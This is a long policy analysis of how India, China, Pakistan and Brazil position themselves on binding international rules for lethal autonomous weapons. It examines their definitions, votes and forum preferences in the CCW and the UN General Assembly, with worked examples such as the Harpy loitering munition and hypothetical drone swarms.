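India's conduct in June 2026 suggests that it objects to the format of talks on military AI rather than the subject. That month governments met in Geneva for three days of informal exchanges on military AI, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes as the first such gathering under UN auspices. The UN's disarmament office convened the opening session with the Netherlands and South Korea, the two governments behind the REAIM summits, and India co-sponsored it. India was thus willing to discuss military AI with those two governments when every UN member could attend.

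Singh told the meeting that the growing number of tracks carried a "real risk of fragmentation", according to NDTV. He said plurilateral efforts, those among a self-selected group of states, should "reinforce and enrich" the established processes and not replace them. The complaint is a little awkward, since the meeting was itself a new track. But nobody there was drafting rules for weapons, and India seems to object much less to new tracks that can't produce such rules.

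He also said that responsibility for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", and that people must keep judgement and oversight throughout a system's life. He wanted discussions on autonomous weapons to respect national jurisdictions and "operational realities". He offered India's framework for trustworthy AI in defence as a starting point. The framework is based on reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy, and India presented it at a side event the same day.

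These five principles describe qualities that a military system should have, and a weapon that picks its own targets could in theory have them all. An army could use them to reject a badly made weapon, but not to decide which weapons to do without, which is what supporters of a ban want to settle. Because the framework is domestic, India can also change it without other countries' agreement.

Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri had presented the same ideas in February, in the statement to the Conference on Disarmament (News On AIR, 2026). He called human judgement and oversight essential for complying with humanitarian law, and said the framework could be a foundation for discussions on how "to appropriately regulate AI in the military domain". He also confirmed that humans would take any decision to use India's nuclear weapons. This is the most specific commitment in the passage on AI, but few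 governments would want to hand that decision to a machine.

Misri also warned against "stigmatizing" emerging technologies, because they could reduce poverty in countries such as India. India repeated the warning in its September statement on autonomous weapons. It is less convincing there, because a rule against using a certain weapon need not restrict AI in farming or medicine, and the guiding principles already protect peaceful uses. The worry makes more sense if India expects a ban to lead to export controls on software and chips with both civilian and military uses, but India did not make that argument in either statement.

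India took a much firmer position on outer space in the same February speech. It said it supports negotiating a legally binding instrument to prevent an arms race there, and that non-binding measures can complement such an instrument but not replace it. India therefore has no general objection to arms treaties, or to writing one while the technology is still developing. It wants the space treaty negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, where, as in the CCW, any one member can block a decision.

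### Does consensus protect delay?

The main criticism of India's position is that a forum where any state can block a decision favours states that want to delay. The critics' best example is the Conference on Disarmament, which India acknowledged in February had been unable to begin substantive negotiations for many years. India did not blame the consensus rule, but called on states to show political will and to take into account the security interests of all.

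Some of the bluntest criticism of the consensus rule in September came from small non-Western states. Panama complained that some parties had turned consensus into a veto, and said it was inadmissible that more than ten years of discussion had not led to negotiations. It proposed cutting the meetings to five days at most if the parties merely renewed the old mandate. Sri Lanka, India's neighbour and a fellow member of the Non-Aligned Movement, said consensus was important but should not be an obstacle to progress.

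Panama and the State of Palestine also raised a way around the problem. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may propose a new protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees. A single objection could not stop the conference from meeting. India's case against parallel forums does not apply to this option, because the conference would take place under the CCW itself. If India still resisted, that would strongly suggest that it values the veto more than the forum. India did not mention Article 8 in either of its September statements.

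India replies to the criticism that rules achieve little without the states that hold the weapons. It put this mildly in September, when it said that the CCW brings together "major military powers alongside a wider membership". Singapore was more explicit, telling the committee that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating autonomous weapons stayed outside it. Japan and South Korea also stressed the need to keep the major states in the process, so the argument is not unique to India or to non-Western states.

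Recent events give this argument some support. Several European states have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it. A government that expects to fight an army not bound by such limits has a reason to avoid them, or to abandon them when the danger grows.

But the argument is weaker when India makes it, because India is among the military powers whose absence would make a treaty less effective. It is partly describing the consequences of its own choice. India could join a protocol itself, whereas Austria can't bring in Russia or the United States. India's membership would make the protocol more valuable to everyone else, including states waiting to see what their rivals do.

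Critics disagree about how much to blame India. In September 2026, Lex International, a Geneva-based philanthropic group, named India alongside the United States, Russia and Israel. Civilsdaily, another exam-preparation site, lists those comments under the heading of opponents. In November, an AFP report published by Geo News named the other three, but not India, as opponents of binding rules. AFP's grouping is fairer, because India voted for the 2025 resolution that those three opposed and has not ruled out an instrument.

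However, India does meet the test for hedging. It supports rules in principle, but it split its vote in 2025 on the paragraph about negotiations, and it insists on a forum where it has a veto while asking for more time there. India could weaken that conclusion by stating the terms on which it would join a binding protocol, but when it asked other states in September to take its security into account, it named none.

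## China: a ban on a narrowly defined class of weapons

China has been more specific than India about the rules it could accept. Since 2018 it has listed five features of the weapons that worry it, and since 2022 it has suggested a treaty banning weapons that have all five. Hardly any weapon that an army would want has all five, so China would give up very little under such a ban.

### From blinding lasers to a ban on use

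China asked for a treaty as early as December 2016, when the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) supported "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS", modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. Its reasons resembled those of campaign groups. China doubted that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and warned that they would make wars cheaper and more frequent. It argued that national legal reviews of new weapons would not solve the problem because they differ from state to state and have no binding force.

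The CCW's parties adopted the blinding-laser protocol in 1995, before such lasers came into wide use. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even though these can also damage eyes. The protocol prohibits using or transferring the banned lasers, but not developing or making them. China had therefore chosen a model with a narrow definition and no restriction on research.

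China made the second limit explicit in April 2018. Kania (2018) recounts in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Chinese delegation announced a "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to campaigners in the room, the delegation stressed that the ban was "limited to use only". On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

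The two announcements are consistent, because a ban on use alone lets a state design a weapon, train with it and stockpile it in case it ever decides to leave the treaty. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons. Governments later added treaties against producing and stockpiling them because they did not think a ban on use was enough.

Days before the announcement, China had circulated a second position paper that left out the 2016 call for a protocol. According to Kania, China asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". China also defined lethal autonomous weapons by the five features in this paper. So within about a week, China appeared to drop the idea of a treaty and then proposed one.

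### Human control in general, a ban in particular

In December 2021 China turned from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) stated that the weapons concerned "must be under human control" and that governments must work to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also urged major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", but it did not call for a ban on any weapon.

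Taken literally, though, the principle of human control would rule out every weapon that operates without it. In a 2022 paper, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a similar ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, they suggested outlawing lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating other autonomous weapons.

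China presented its own version of the two-tier approach that summer, in a *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" systems and regulate "acceptable" ones. An acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, people can suspend it at any time, and it complies with humanitarian law. Each country would choose its own measures for these weapons "based on their own national situation". An unacceptable weapon has these features:

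1. **Lethality:** it carries enough of a lethal payload, and has the means to deliver it.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control "during the entire process of executing a task".
3. **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

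The paper is slightly confusing about how the five characteristics combine. China introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", as though the characteristics were only examples, but in the next paragraph it proposed a legal instrument against systems "with all of the five characteristics". A weapon that lacks even one therefore escapes the ban. The phrase "not limited to" does little to widen the ban, because requiring a sixth characteristic would make it even narrower.

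The ban covers only weapons that have all five features. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four, which gives sixteen combinations, and the ban covers one of them. If it required lethality and at least one other feature, it would cover fifteen. Some of these combinations are unrealistic, but the difference is still very large.

The fourth feature makes the proposal narrower than it first appears. Existing law already forbids the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, so every weapon covered by China's ban would already be illegal to use. A treaty could still add a ban on building or owning such weapons. China's 2022 wording, a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", allows for that and omits the earlier phrase "use only". But China again gave the blinding-laser protocol as its example, which suggests that it still had a ban on use and transfer in mind.

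China's proposal also leaves a gap between its acceptable and unacceptable categories. A drone that attacks only tanks but cannot be recalled is not acceptable on China's terms, because people cannot suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either, because it does not kill regardless of target. China did not explain how such a weapon should be treated. Any treaty based on its proposal would have to settle this, since many of the weapons that governments argue about fall into neither category.

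### A loitering munition and a drone swarm

The Harpy, the radar-hunting loitering munition, is a useful first case because it is real and clearly selects its own targets.

For a second case, suppose an army launches forty armed drones with orders to destroy armoured vehicles in a certain valley. The drones share sensor data, divide the targets among themselves and attack without human approval. An operator watches and can call them all off. In a more extreme version, the swarm has no link to an operator and its software continues to learn during the flight.

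| Feature | Harpy | Supervised swarm | Unsupervised, learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | Disputable | No | Disputable |
| No means of termination | Only if the crew cannot recall it | No | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| Evolution beyond expectations | No | No | Possibly |
| Covered by China's ban | No | No | No |

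The Harpy carries a warhead, so it meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on when the "task" begins. If it begins at launch, nobody controls the aircraft while it carries out the task. If it includes the planning, the crew has taken part by choosing the area and loading the radar signals. Kania takes the second reading and concludes that even limited human involvement would put a weapon outside the definition. But the Harpy would fall outside it either way, because it attacks only signals that match its library and does not learn new ones.

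The supervised swarm has only one of the five features, even though no one approves its individual attacks. Its drones adapt by reassigning a target when one of them is shot down, but they follow rules their designers wrote and tested.

The unsupervised swarm comes closest to being banned. It might have four of the features, but it targets armoured vehicles rather than everything in the valley. If its software often mistook buses for troop carriers, it could kill many civilians and still fall outside the ban, because China's wording covers weapons that attack regardless of what the target is, not weapons that misidentify it. Existing law might well forbid the attack anyway.

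An engineer could also easily take a weapon out of the banned category, for example by adding an abort command. It is less clear what would happen if the enemy jammed the signal carrying that command. China encouraged more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution but did not ask for any on termination.

The ban would cover weapons that kill indiscriminately, cannot be stopped, and develop abilities their makers did not foresee. Such weapons would endanger the army that launched them, so commanders would have little reason to want them.

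The expert group's September 2026 characterization covers the Harpy and both swarms, since none of them needs an operator to choose its targets. China joined the consensus on that wording. This would have been a big concession in 2018, when China used the five features to define lethal autonomous weapons in general. But in 2022 it used them only to identify the unacceptable ones, and added that its two categories would not hamper further work on the definition. China can therefore accept a broad class of autonomous weapons and still insist that states ban only a tiny part of it.

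### The case for definitions first

China's best argument is that governments can't judge a ban before they know what it covers. A government that accepts a ban in principle first may later find that it includes the automatic guns on its ships. In 2016 China called agreement on definition and scope the "precondition" for discussing anything else. It objected to "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. In 2022 it was still asking the expert group to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

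Vague terms also make selective enforcement easier. If a treaty required "meaningful" control without saying how much, an influential government could condemn a rival's drone and excuse a similar one of its own, with no agreed standard for settling the dispute. China has particular reason to worry about this because the United States can more easily find allies to support its reading of a treaty.

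Developing countries have a further interest in a narrow ban. The software that lets drones fly together can be useful in farming as well as war, and rich countries might cite a broad ban to justify refusing to sell it. In 2021 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed "overstretching the notion of national security" and asked governments to remove man-made barriers in science and technology, so that all countries could benefit from technological progress and use technology peacefully. India makes a similar argument, but China linked it more directly to existing restrictions on trade in technology.

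Chinese diplomats don't accept that their definition is narrow. The forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes a study in which researchers interviewed Chinese delegates to the expert group, who believed that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. To them, the five features describe a future danger, and the blinding-laser protocol shows that states can ban a weapon before it spreads. A ban that places few limits on armies is also more likely to attract the major military powers.

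I find the argument about order convincing, but it supports a precise definition, not a narrow one. The expert group's characterization is at least as precise as China's five features and covers far more weapons. Some of China's wording is rather vague. A learning weapon has the fifth feature only if its abilities grow "in a degree exceeding human expectations", and it is hard to say whose expectations count or how an inspector would find out what they were.

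The argument about access has a similar weakness, because a treaty could ban swarms that attack people without approval and explicitly allow the sale of flight software. China could ask for such a clause in return for accepting a wider ban.

### "When the conditions are mature"

By the mid-2020s, China was attaching a condition to its support for a treaty. In the First Committee in October 2025, its delegation called the CCW the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", according to the statement published by China's foreign ministry. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako quotes a nearly identical phrase from 2024 and explains that China first wants consensus on how to define the weapons and on the scope of the rules.

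None of China's other papers that year proposed a ban. In April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs submitted *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) to the UN. The paper repeated that weapons must be under human control, suggested testing military AI according to its level of risk, and left each country to develop its own laws. In November, China sent the CCW's parties a *Working paper* (2025), much of it about clearing mines. It expressed hope that the expert group would achieve "substantive progress as soon as possible", but did not mention a binding instrument.

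During the work on the rolling text, the United States objected to the language of human control more strongly than China's papers do. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. China had used the term for years, but it constrains China less than it might constrain others, because China lets each government decide how to exercise control over the weapons China considers acceptable.

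China spoke first in the general debate when the CCW's preparatory committee met in September. According to the United Nations transcript, it favoured "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoped that the expert group's report would lead to "a commonly acceptable plan of work". Unlike Sri Lanka, which spoke next, China did not ask for an explicit mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and the plan of work it hoped for could consist of more discussion.

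It is difficult to hold China to its condition. The agreement on a working characterization met part of it, but there is still no consensus on the scope of the rules. China can block that consensus itself and then accurately say that conditions are not mature.

### Strategic ambiguity and the abstentions

Kania interpreted China's position in 2018 as "strategic ambiguity". On this reading, China sides with supporters of a ban in its speeches but words its proposals so that its own programmes can continue. The changes between 2016 and 2018 support this reading, as does the Chinese military's 2011 dictionary definition of an AI weapon, which includes any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Kania also suggested that China may have hoped to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion has more influence on what the military may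 do.

Mako reaches a similar conclusion from later evidence. By early 2026 China had not changed the cumulative test, and Mako calls its position comfortable and low-risk. He adds that the test makes it harder to say who must answer for an unlawful attack when a weapon is largely autonomous but a person still has some "appropriate" involvement. However, he wrongly describes China as a supporter of "meaningful human control", a phrase that China rejected as vague in 2016. Its papers of 2021, 2022 and 2025 refer only to "human control".

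Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode's *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023) instead studies practices, meaning what people regularly say and do, in both the negotiations and weapons development. The interviews with Chinese delegates quoted in the forum post appear to come from this work. An approach like this allows for the possibility that nobody planned the inconsistency in China's policy, and that it came from diplomats who worry about future American weapons and engineers who build Chinese ones. China's definition is still narrow, and the passage reporting the delegates' view describes it as "restrictive" and its threshold as "extremely high".

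Neither explanation easily accounts for China's abstentions in the General Assembly. If China mainly wanted credit for supporting a ban, it should have voted for the resolutions, which are not binding. Yet it abstained on the first three, and in 2025 it abstained even on paragraphs that no state opposed.

The abstentions make more sense if China wanted above all to keep its options open. Abstaining lets it avoid endorsing language that others could cite against it in Geneva, without joining Russia in open opposition. This explanation is closer to what Kania called a preference for optionality than to a campaign to embarrass democracies.

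If China sincerely believes that definitions should come first, that would explain why it did not support the 2025 paragraph that mentions future negotiations, but not the other ten abstentions. China wrote in 2016 that humanitarian law should govern these weapons, so it had no obvious reason to avoid saying so in New York. Its preference for the CCW cannot explain the votes either, because the 2025 resolution left the negotiations there.

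China meets the test for hedging mainly through its definition of the weapons to be banned. It supports a ban in principle, but that ban would not cover the Harpy or any swarm that tries to find particular targets. China would meet the test even if its delegates sincerely feared machines without human oversight, because the proposal leaves it free to build and use almost all other autonomous weapons.

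### November 2026

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists China and Iran with European and NATO states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol at the review conference in November. Russia led the objections and, according to diplomats quoted there, deliberately used up time.

"Support or willingness" covers a wide range of positions. The same summary says Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law, although they too are European members of NATO. China's willingness to have a protocol was not new, since it had asked for one ten years earlier. A willingness to ban weapons that lack one or more of the five features would have been new, but the summary mentions no such change. It also does not list China among the seven countries that pushed for a treaty within a year.

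The conference's two-year mandate suits China, which can use the time either to support a binding text based on its own definition or to wait for conditions to mature.

In the same week, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Bot Mutiny, American delegates told the Geneva conference that the two leaders had talked about the need for human control over autonomous weapons, but the United States remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

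US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. Two years earlier, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written accounts. Without a text, neither government can hold the other to the wording, and the two may not even describe the agreement in the same way.

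Even if both leaders agreed to exactly what Bessent described, the agreement would restrict few weapons. A person can be "involved" in a decision by choosing the area a Harpy will search, hours before it finds a radar. China's phrase sounds stricter, but since 2021 China has used much the same words for weapons it wants to keep legal.

Three days after the conference ended, China's UN ambassador Fu Cong told the Security Council that AI and unmanned systems could become powerful tools for maintaining peace but could also escalate conflicts (People's Daily, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). China had made the same point about autonomous weapons in 2022, when it called them both a tool of national security and a humanitarian concern. In 2016, when China first asked for a protocol, it described only one useful role for them, in places contaminated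 by nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and wrote mostly about the harm they would do.

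## Pakistan: a treaty that leaves no state less secure

Pakistan called for a ban on autonomous weapons in May 2013, a year before the CCW held its first informal meeting about them. It has since proposed detailed rules that would restrict weapons already in service, and it voted for every paragraph of the 2025 General Assembly resolution. It shows few of the signs of hedging that India and China show. But it is unclear whether Pakistan would join the treaty it asks for if India stayed out.

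### "One-sided killing"

Pakistan made its call in the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights body. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, had recommended that every state declare a moratorium on "lethal autonomous robotics". *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013) records how about two dozen states responded. Sierra Leone and Cuba supported the moratorium, the United Kingdom opposed a ban, and Pakistan wanted governments to go beyond moratoria and consider a ban. India also spoke in the session but did not discuss the robots.

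Pakistan's delegate, Mariam Aftab, said that when one side bears only economic costs and its fighters face no danger, the result "is no longer war but one-sided killing". She said this would also make war more frequent, and that developing countries would suffer most, because they had borne the brunt of wars since the end of the Cold War. Like China three years later, she took the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers as her model and spoke of a ban on use. But she also wanted restrictions at the earliest possible stage of development, because experience with drones showed that such technology is "almost impossible to restrict" once it is in operation.

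The United States had been carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan's border areas since 2004, and Iran's delegate complained about American robotic weapons in Pakistan during the same debate. Pakistan's advocacy therefore seems to have begun as a response to American drones over its own territory rather than to India.

According to Wareham, Aftab's written speech mentioned developing countries "who may not have access to this technology", but Aftab left those words out when she spoke. Speakers had at most three minutes, so she may only have been saving time. Still, the phrase is unusually frank about Pakistan's interest, since a country that can't build a weapon loses little if everyone is banned from having it.

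By 2016 Pakistan was calling for a pre-emptive ban on further development as well as use. It also said states already developing these weapons should stop producing them at once.

### What Pakistan would ban

The fullest version of Pakistan's position is Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023), which its delegation gave to the expert group that March. It follows the two-tier approach. Pakistan would prohibit the development, deployment and use of an autonomous weapon that:

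- lacks "human control over the decision to use force";
- cannot tell civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering, from combatants, or targets civilian objects indiscriminately;
- causes unnecessary suffering;
- cannot take all feasible precautions to protect civilians during an attack;
- causes civilian harm that exceeds the expected military advantage;
- has effects that people cannot adequately predict, understand and explain.

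Any one of these features appears to be enough for a ban, because Pakistan argued in the same paper that a weapon that selects and attacks targets outside human control already violates humanitarian law. China's ban would cover only weapons with all five of the features it lists.

Most of Pakistan's list restates existing law. The items on human control and predictable effects go further, and states have struggled to reach consensus on predictable effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the CCW's preparatory committee in September 2026 that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support in the expert group but was missing from the final text.

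Weapons under human control would still face strict limits. They could not change their targeting parameters without a person's explicit approval. They could operate only within a limited area and time, and someone would have to be able to interrupt them at every stage. They could attack only "objects which are military objectives by nature", such as tanks. Humanitarian law is more permissive, since even a house becomes a lawful target when soldiers fire from it. Read literally, Pakistan's wording would also stop these weapons from targeting people, because people are not objects.

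The most demanding limit would allow the weapons to operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, which would keep them out of almost every town. It would also give other governments an easy reason to reject the proposal, because the law of armed conflict permits some incidental harm to civilians and those governments' armies plan on that basis.

Pakistan did not define "human control over the decision to use force", although its main prohibition depends on that phrase. If control means that a person approves each attack, the Harpy would be banned, because it selects which radar to attack by itself. If choosing the area and loading the radar signals counts as control, the Harpy would be regulated instead. Its crew would have to be able to call it off, and could not launch it towards a radar at a civilian airport. Pakistan's proposal would restrict the Harpy under either definition,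 while China's ban would not apply to it.

The stricter reading would also ban naval guns that automatically fire at incoming missiles, and some of Pakistan's own frigates carry such guns. Pakistan made no exception for defensive weapons. It may have been willing to give up the automatic mode, but more likely it had the looser reading in mind or expected to settle the matter in negotiations. It suggested that a treaty might need a technical annex, which would be an obvious place to address such guns.

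Another gap in the proposal is that its prohibitions cover development, deployment and use, but not transfer or stockpiling. A country that imports many of its weapons, as Pakistan does, could in theory buy a banned system and keep it in storage.

In the March 2026 session of the expert group, some delegations objected that the term "human control" does not appear in humanitarian law. According to Varella, Pakistan replied that governments should instead ask whether a safeguard can meet the challenges of this century. This is a reasonable reply, since a new treaty would have little point if it could use only terms already found in existing law.

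### Rules that others can check

Pakistan also asked for provisions on compliance and verification, which India and China have not stressed. It called national weapons reviews useful but insufficient, and said the expert group should not "confer legitimacy on national measures, which cannot be verified". In its view, voluntary confidence-building steps could complement binding rules but not replace them. India's suggestion that states meet to compare their national practices would meet none of these demands.

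A country with a powerful rival would understandably want to verify a ban, but that would be very hard. A software update can turn a loitering munition that needs an operator's approval into one that doesn't. Inspectors would have to read the code and then make sure nobody changed it after they left. None of the CCW's protocols provides for inspections, and it is hard to imagine either India or Pakistan opening its weapons software to the other.

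Pakistan's demand for verification may therefore be sincere and still delay a treaty. If Pakistan made verification a condition for joining, it could support negotiations for years without having to accept the result. In 2023 it called verification provisions "key ingredients" but did not say whether it would accept a treaty without them.

### The security argument

Many supporters of a treaty argue for it mainly as a way to protect civilians. Pakistan argues as much from security, and justifies this by citing the CCW's preamble, which mentions détente and an end to the arms race.

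Pakistan argues that a state will start a war more readily if it can fight without losing soldiers. In 2021 it told the First Committee that this would lower the threshold for armed conflict. The 2023 paper adds that autonomous weapons could make pre-emptive strikes more attractive and allow clandestine killings on another state's territory. The weaker side would then look for other ways to hit back and might be tempted to break humanitarian law. Reprisals could follow one another faster than governments could stop them.

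Such a spiral would be especially dangerous between nuclear rivals. In a submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan argued that deterrence depends on human rationality and perception, and that AI could remove or weaken both. Pakistan supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urges every nuclear-armed state to commit to it.

Part of this argument also applies to cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which spare the attacker's soldiers too, yet Pakistan does not propose to ban them. A government that has lost only a machine may also find it easier not to retaliate. Autonomy adds speed and unpredictability, which Pakistan mentions, and these are better reasons for a special rule.

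Pakistan's assumption that the weapons favour rich and technologically advanced states may also be wrong. Ukraine has used cheap drones to hold off a larger army. If autonomous weapons turn out to be cheap, they could help Pakistan against India's bigger forces, and Pakistan would have less reason to want a ban.

Pakistan bases this position on a principle it applies to arms control in general. In October 2025 it asked governments to act on the General Assembly's assurance, given at its first special session on disarmament in 1978, that "every state has an equal right to security". On this view, a treaty that binds everyone equally can still be unfair if it leaves one side far stronger than the other. Pakistan therefore also wants disarmament talks to address the reasons states arm, including threats from neighbours with larger forces.

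The principle can justify refusing a treaty as well as asking for one. From 2009 Pakistan used the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament to block negotiations on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. It objected that a ban covering only new production would leave India with a larger stock. India makes much the same argument when it cites different "security realities" to ask for more time on autonomous weapons.

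### Forum, neighbour and drones

When the General Assembly took up autonomous weapons in 2023, Pakistan said the discussions should continue in the CCW's expert group and lead to a new protocol. It also said other disarmament bodies could deal with military AI more broadly, as long as they avoided duplication. Pakistan nevertheless voted for that year's resolution, and for the 2024 one that set up consultations in New York. Its preference for the CCW is a weak sign of hedging, because it has not led Pakistan to resist work elsewhere.

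Pakistan has also put pressure on the states that use the veto. It called on a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations on a binding instrument, according to *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*, a report by the state news agency APP.

Pakistan's position on cluster munitions gives more reason for doubt. It told a meeting on those weapons that it does not support important arms treaties made outside the UN framework, that the CCW was the right forum, and that some states have security needs arising from their "peculiar security environment". Neither Pakistan nor India has joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. But both have joined all five of the CCW's protocols, so Pakistan does accept binding limits on its weapons, at least when its rival accepts them too.

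Pakistan's proposals on autonomous weapons contain no such condition. Pakistan (2025) complained to the First Committee that "one State" in South Asia had adopted aggressive security concepts, and denied being in an arms race. Later in the statement it asked for a protocol on autonomous weapons, without linking this request to its complaint. But its 2023 proposal ends by warning that if states failed to agree on rules, they would be obliged to "defend themselves with the capabilities at their disposal". Pakistan thus left itself a justification for building the weapons if the talks failed.

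Pakistan has armed drones of its own and has bought others from China and Türkiye. Its proposal would still allow drones whose operators pick the target and order the strike, so having armed drones doesn't necessarily contradict it. Buying a loitering munition that selects its own targets would be much harder to reconcile with the proposal.

By November 2025, Pakistan had joined Brazil's joint statement on readiness to negotiate. In September 2026, Brazil delivered another for 47 states, but the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee does not list them, so it is unclear whether Pakistan was included. Pakistan did not speak when the committee debated the group's next mandate on 8 September, although many other supporters of a treaty did.

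It is also unclear what Pakistan told the review conference in November. Its earlier statements would place it among the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules soon, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Like every other party, it let the weaker outcome pass.

### Sincere, or merely cheap?

On a charitable reading, Pakistan wants the treaty because it would gain from it, which makes its advocacy more believable. India has more money and a larger technology industry, so Pakistan would probably lose a race in autonomous weapons. Pakistani officials are fairly open about this concern. According to ISSI, a think tank in Islamabad, a diplomat presented the treaty proposal at a seminar in the city where an adviser to the body that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal talked about India's acquisition of Predator drones and S-400 air-defence missiles.

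A sceptic would answer that Pakistan can ask for almost anything because India and the large powers will refuse, so it gets credit with campaigners and developing countries and embarrasses India without ever having to give up a weapon. Pakistan has voted for treaties before without joining them. In 1996 it voted for the treaty banning nuclear tests, which India opposed, but Pakistan has never signed it. It also voted for the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and four years later was still conducting a national review of it.

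However, some Pakistanis evidently think the advocacy has drawbacks. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis from ISSRA, a research institute at Pakistan's National Defence University, describes the country's strong stance as perhaps "a bit premature", given that India will inevitably develop the weapons. It still recommends staying on the current course, and suggests working through the General Assembly, where the states that oppose regulation have less power to stop it. This would be odd advice if the government were counting on a veto.

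The two readings also overlap. Pakistan may sincerely advocate a treaty that binds India and still have no intention of joining one that doesn't. Its record on the nuclear test ban, the CCW protocols and the treaty on cluster munitions fits this pattern.

Pakistan could show that its commitment goes further by acting alone. In the 2013 debate, France said that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently. Pakistan could make a similar declaration about the weapons its own proposal would ban, and its later purchases would show whether it meant it. If it bought such weapons while the talks continued, the sceptical reading would become much more plausible. If Pakistan demanded that India ratify any protocol before it takes effect, that would show that Pakistan's support is conditional, though not that it is insincere.

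The majority route under Article 8 of the CCW would be another test. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number of parties needed to call a negotiating conference at 65 and counts 66 as ready to negotiate. With a margin of one, Pakistan's support could decide whether the conference takes place. If Pakistan were relying on others to refuse, it would have good reason to withhold that support.

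## Brazil: from chairing the talks to asking for a binding protocol

Brazil has asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2018. Unlike Pakistan, it has no hostile neighbour whose refusal to join would give it a reason to stay out. It has written proposals, sponsored resolutions and gathered other governments' support for negotiations, so it is an advocate of a treaty rather than a hedger. However, it has been vague about which weapons it would ban, and it has stayed out of an earlier arms treaty that other states negotiated outside the CCW.

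### From the 2018 proposal to the chair

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW's parties start negotiating a binding instrument to guarantee "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, meaning the selection and attack of targets. A majority of states wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2019, according to Stop Killer Robots, but the session ended without agreement on how to keep humans in control.

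The three governments were asking mainly for a duty rather than a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* records that Brazil repeated the proposal at the UN and asked for a "legally binding positive obligation" to ensure human control, while Cuba, Mexico and Pakistan called for a prohibition of fully autonomous weapons. Such a duty would rule out weapons that nobody can control, but governments could still argue about what human control requires for other weapons. By 2021 Brazil also wanted bans. Human Rights Watch (2021) reports that Brazil, which usually spoke with Chile and Mexico that year, joined them in calling for prohibitions on weapons that would, for example, make life-and-death decisions.

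The expert group failed to adopt a substantive report in 2021. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attributes much of the failure to Russia and a handful of other delegations, particularly India and Cuba. The Brazilian ambassador Flávio Damico chaired the group in 2022 and 2023. In his first year, 23 governments submitted a paper that stressed the human element in the use of force (Argentina and others, 2022). Chile and Mexico signed it but Brazil did not, presumably because a chair has to look neutral. That may also be why Brazil did not sponsor the General Assembly's 2023 resolution.

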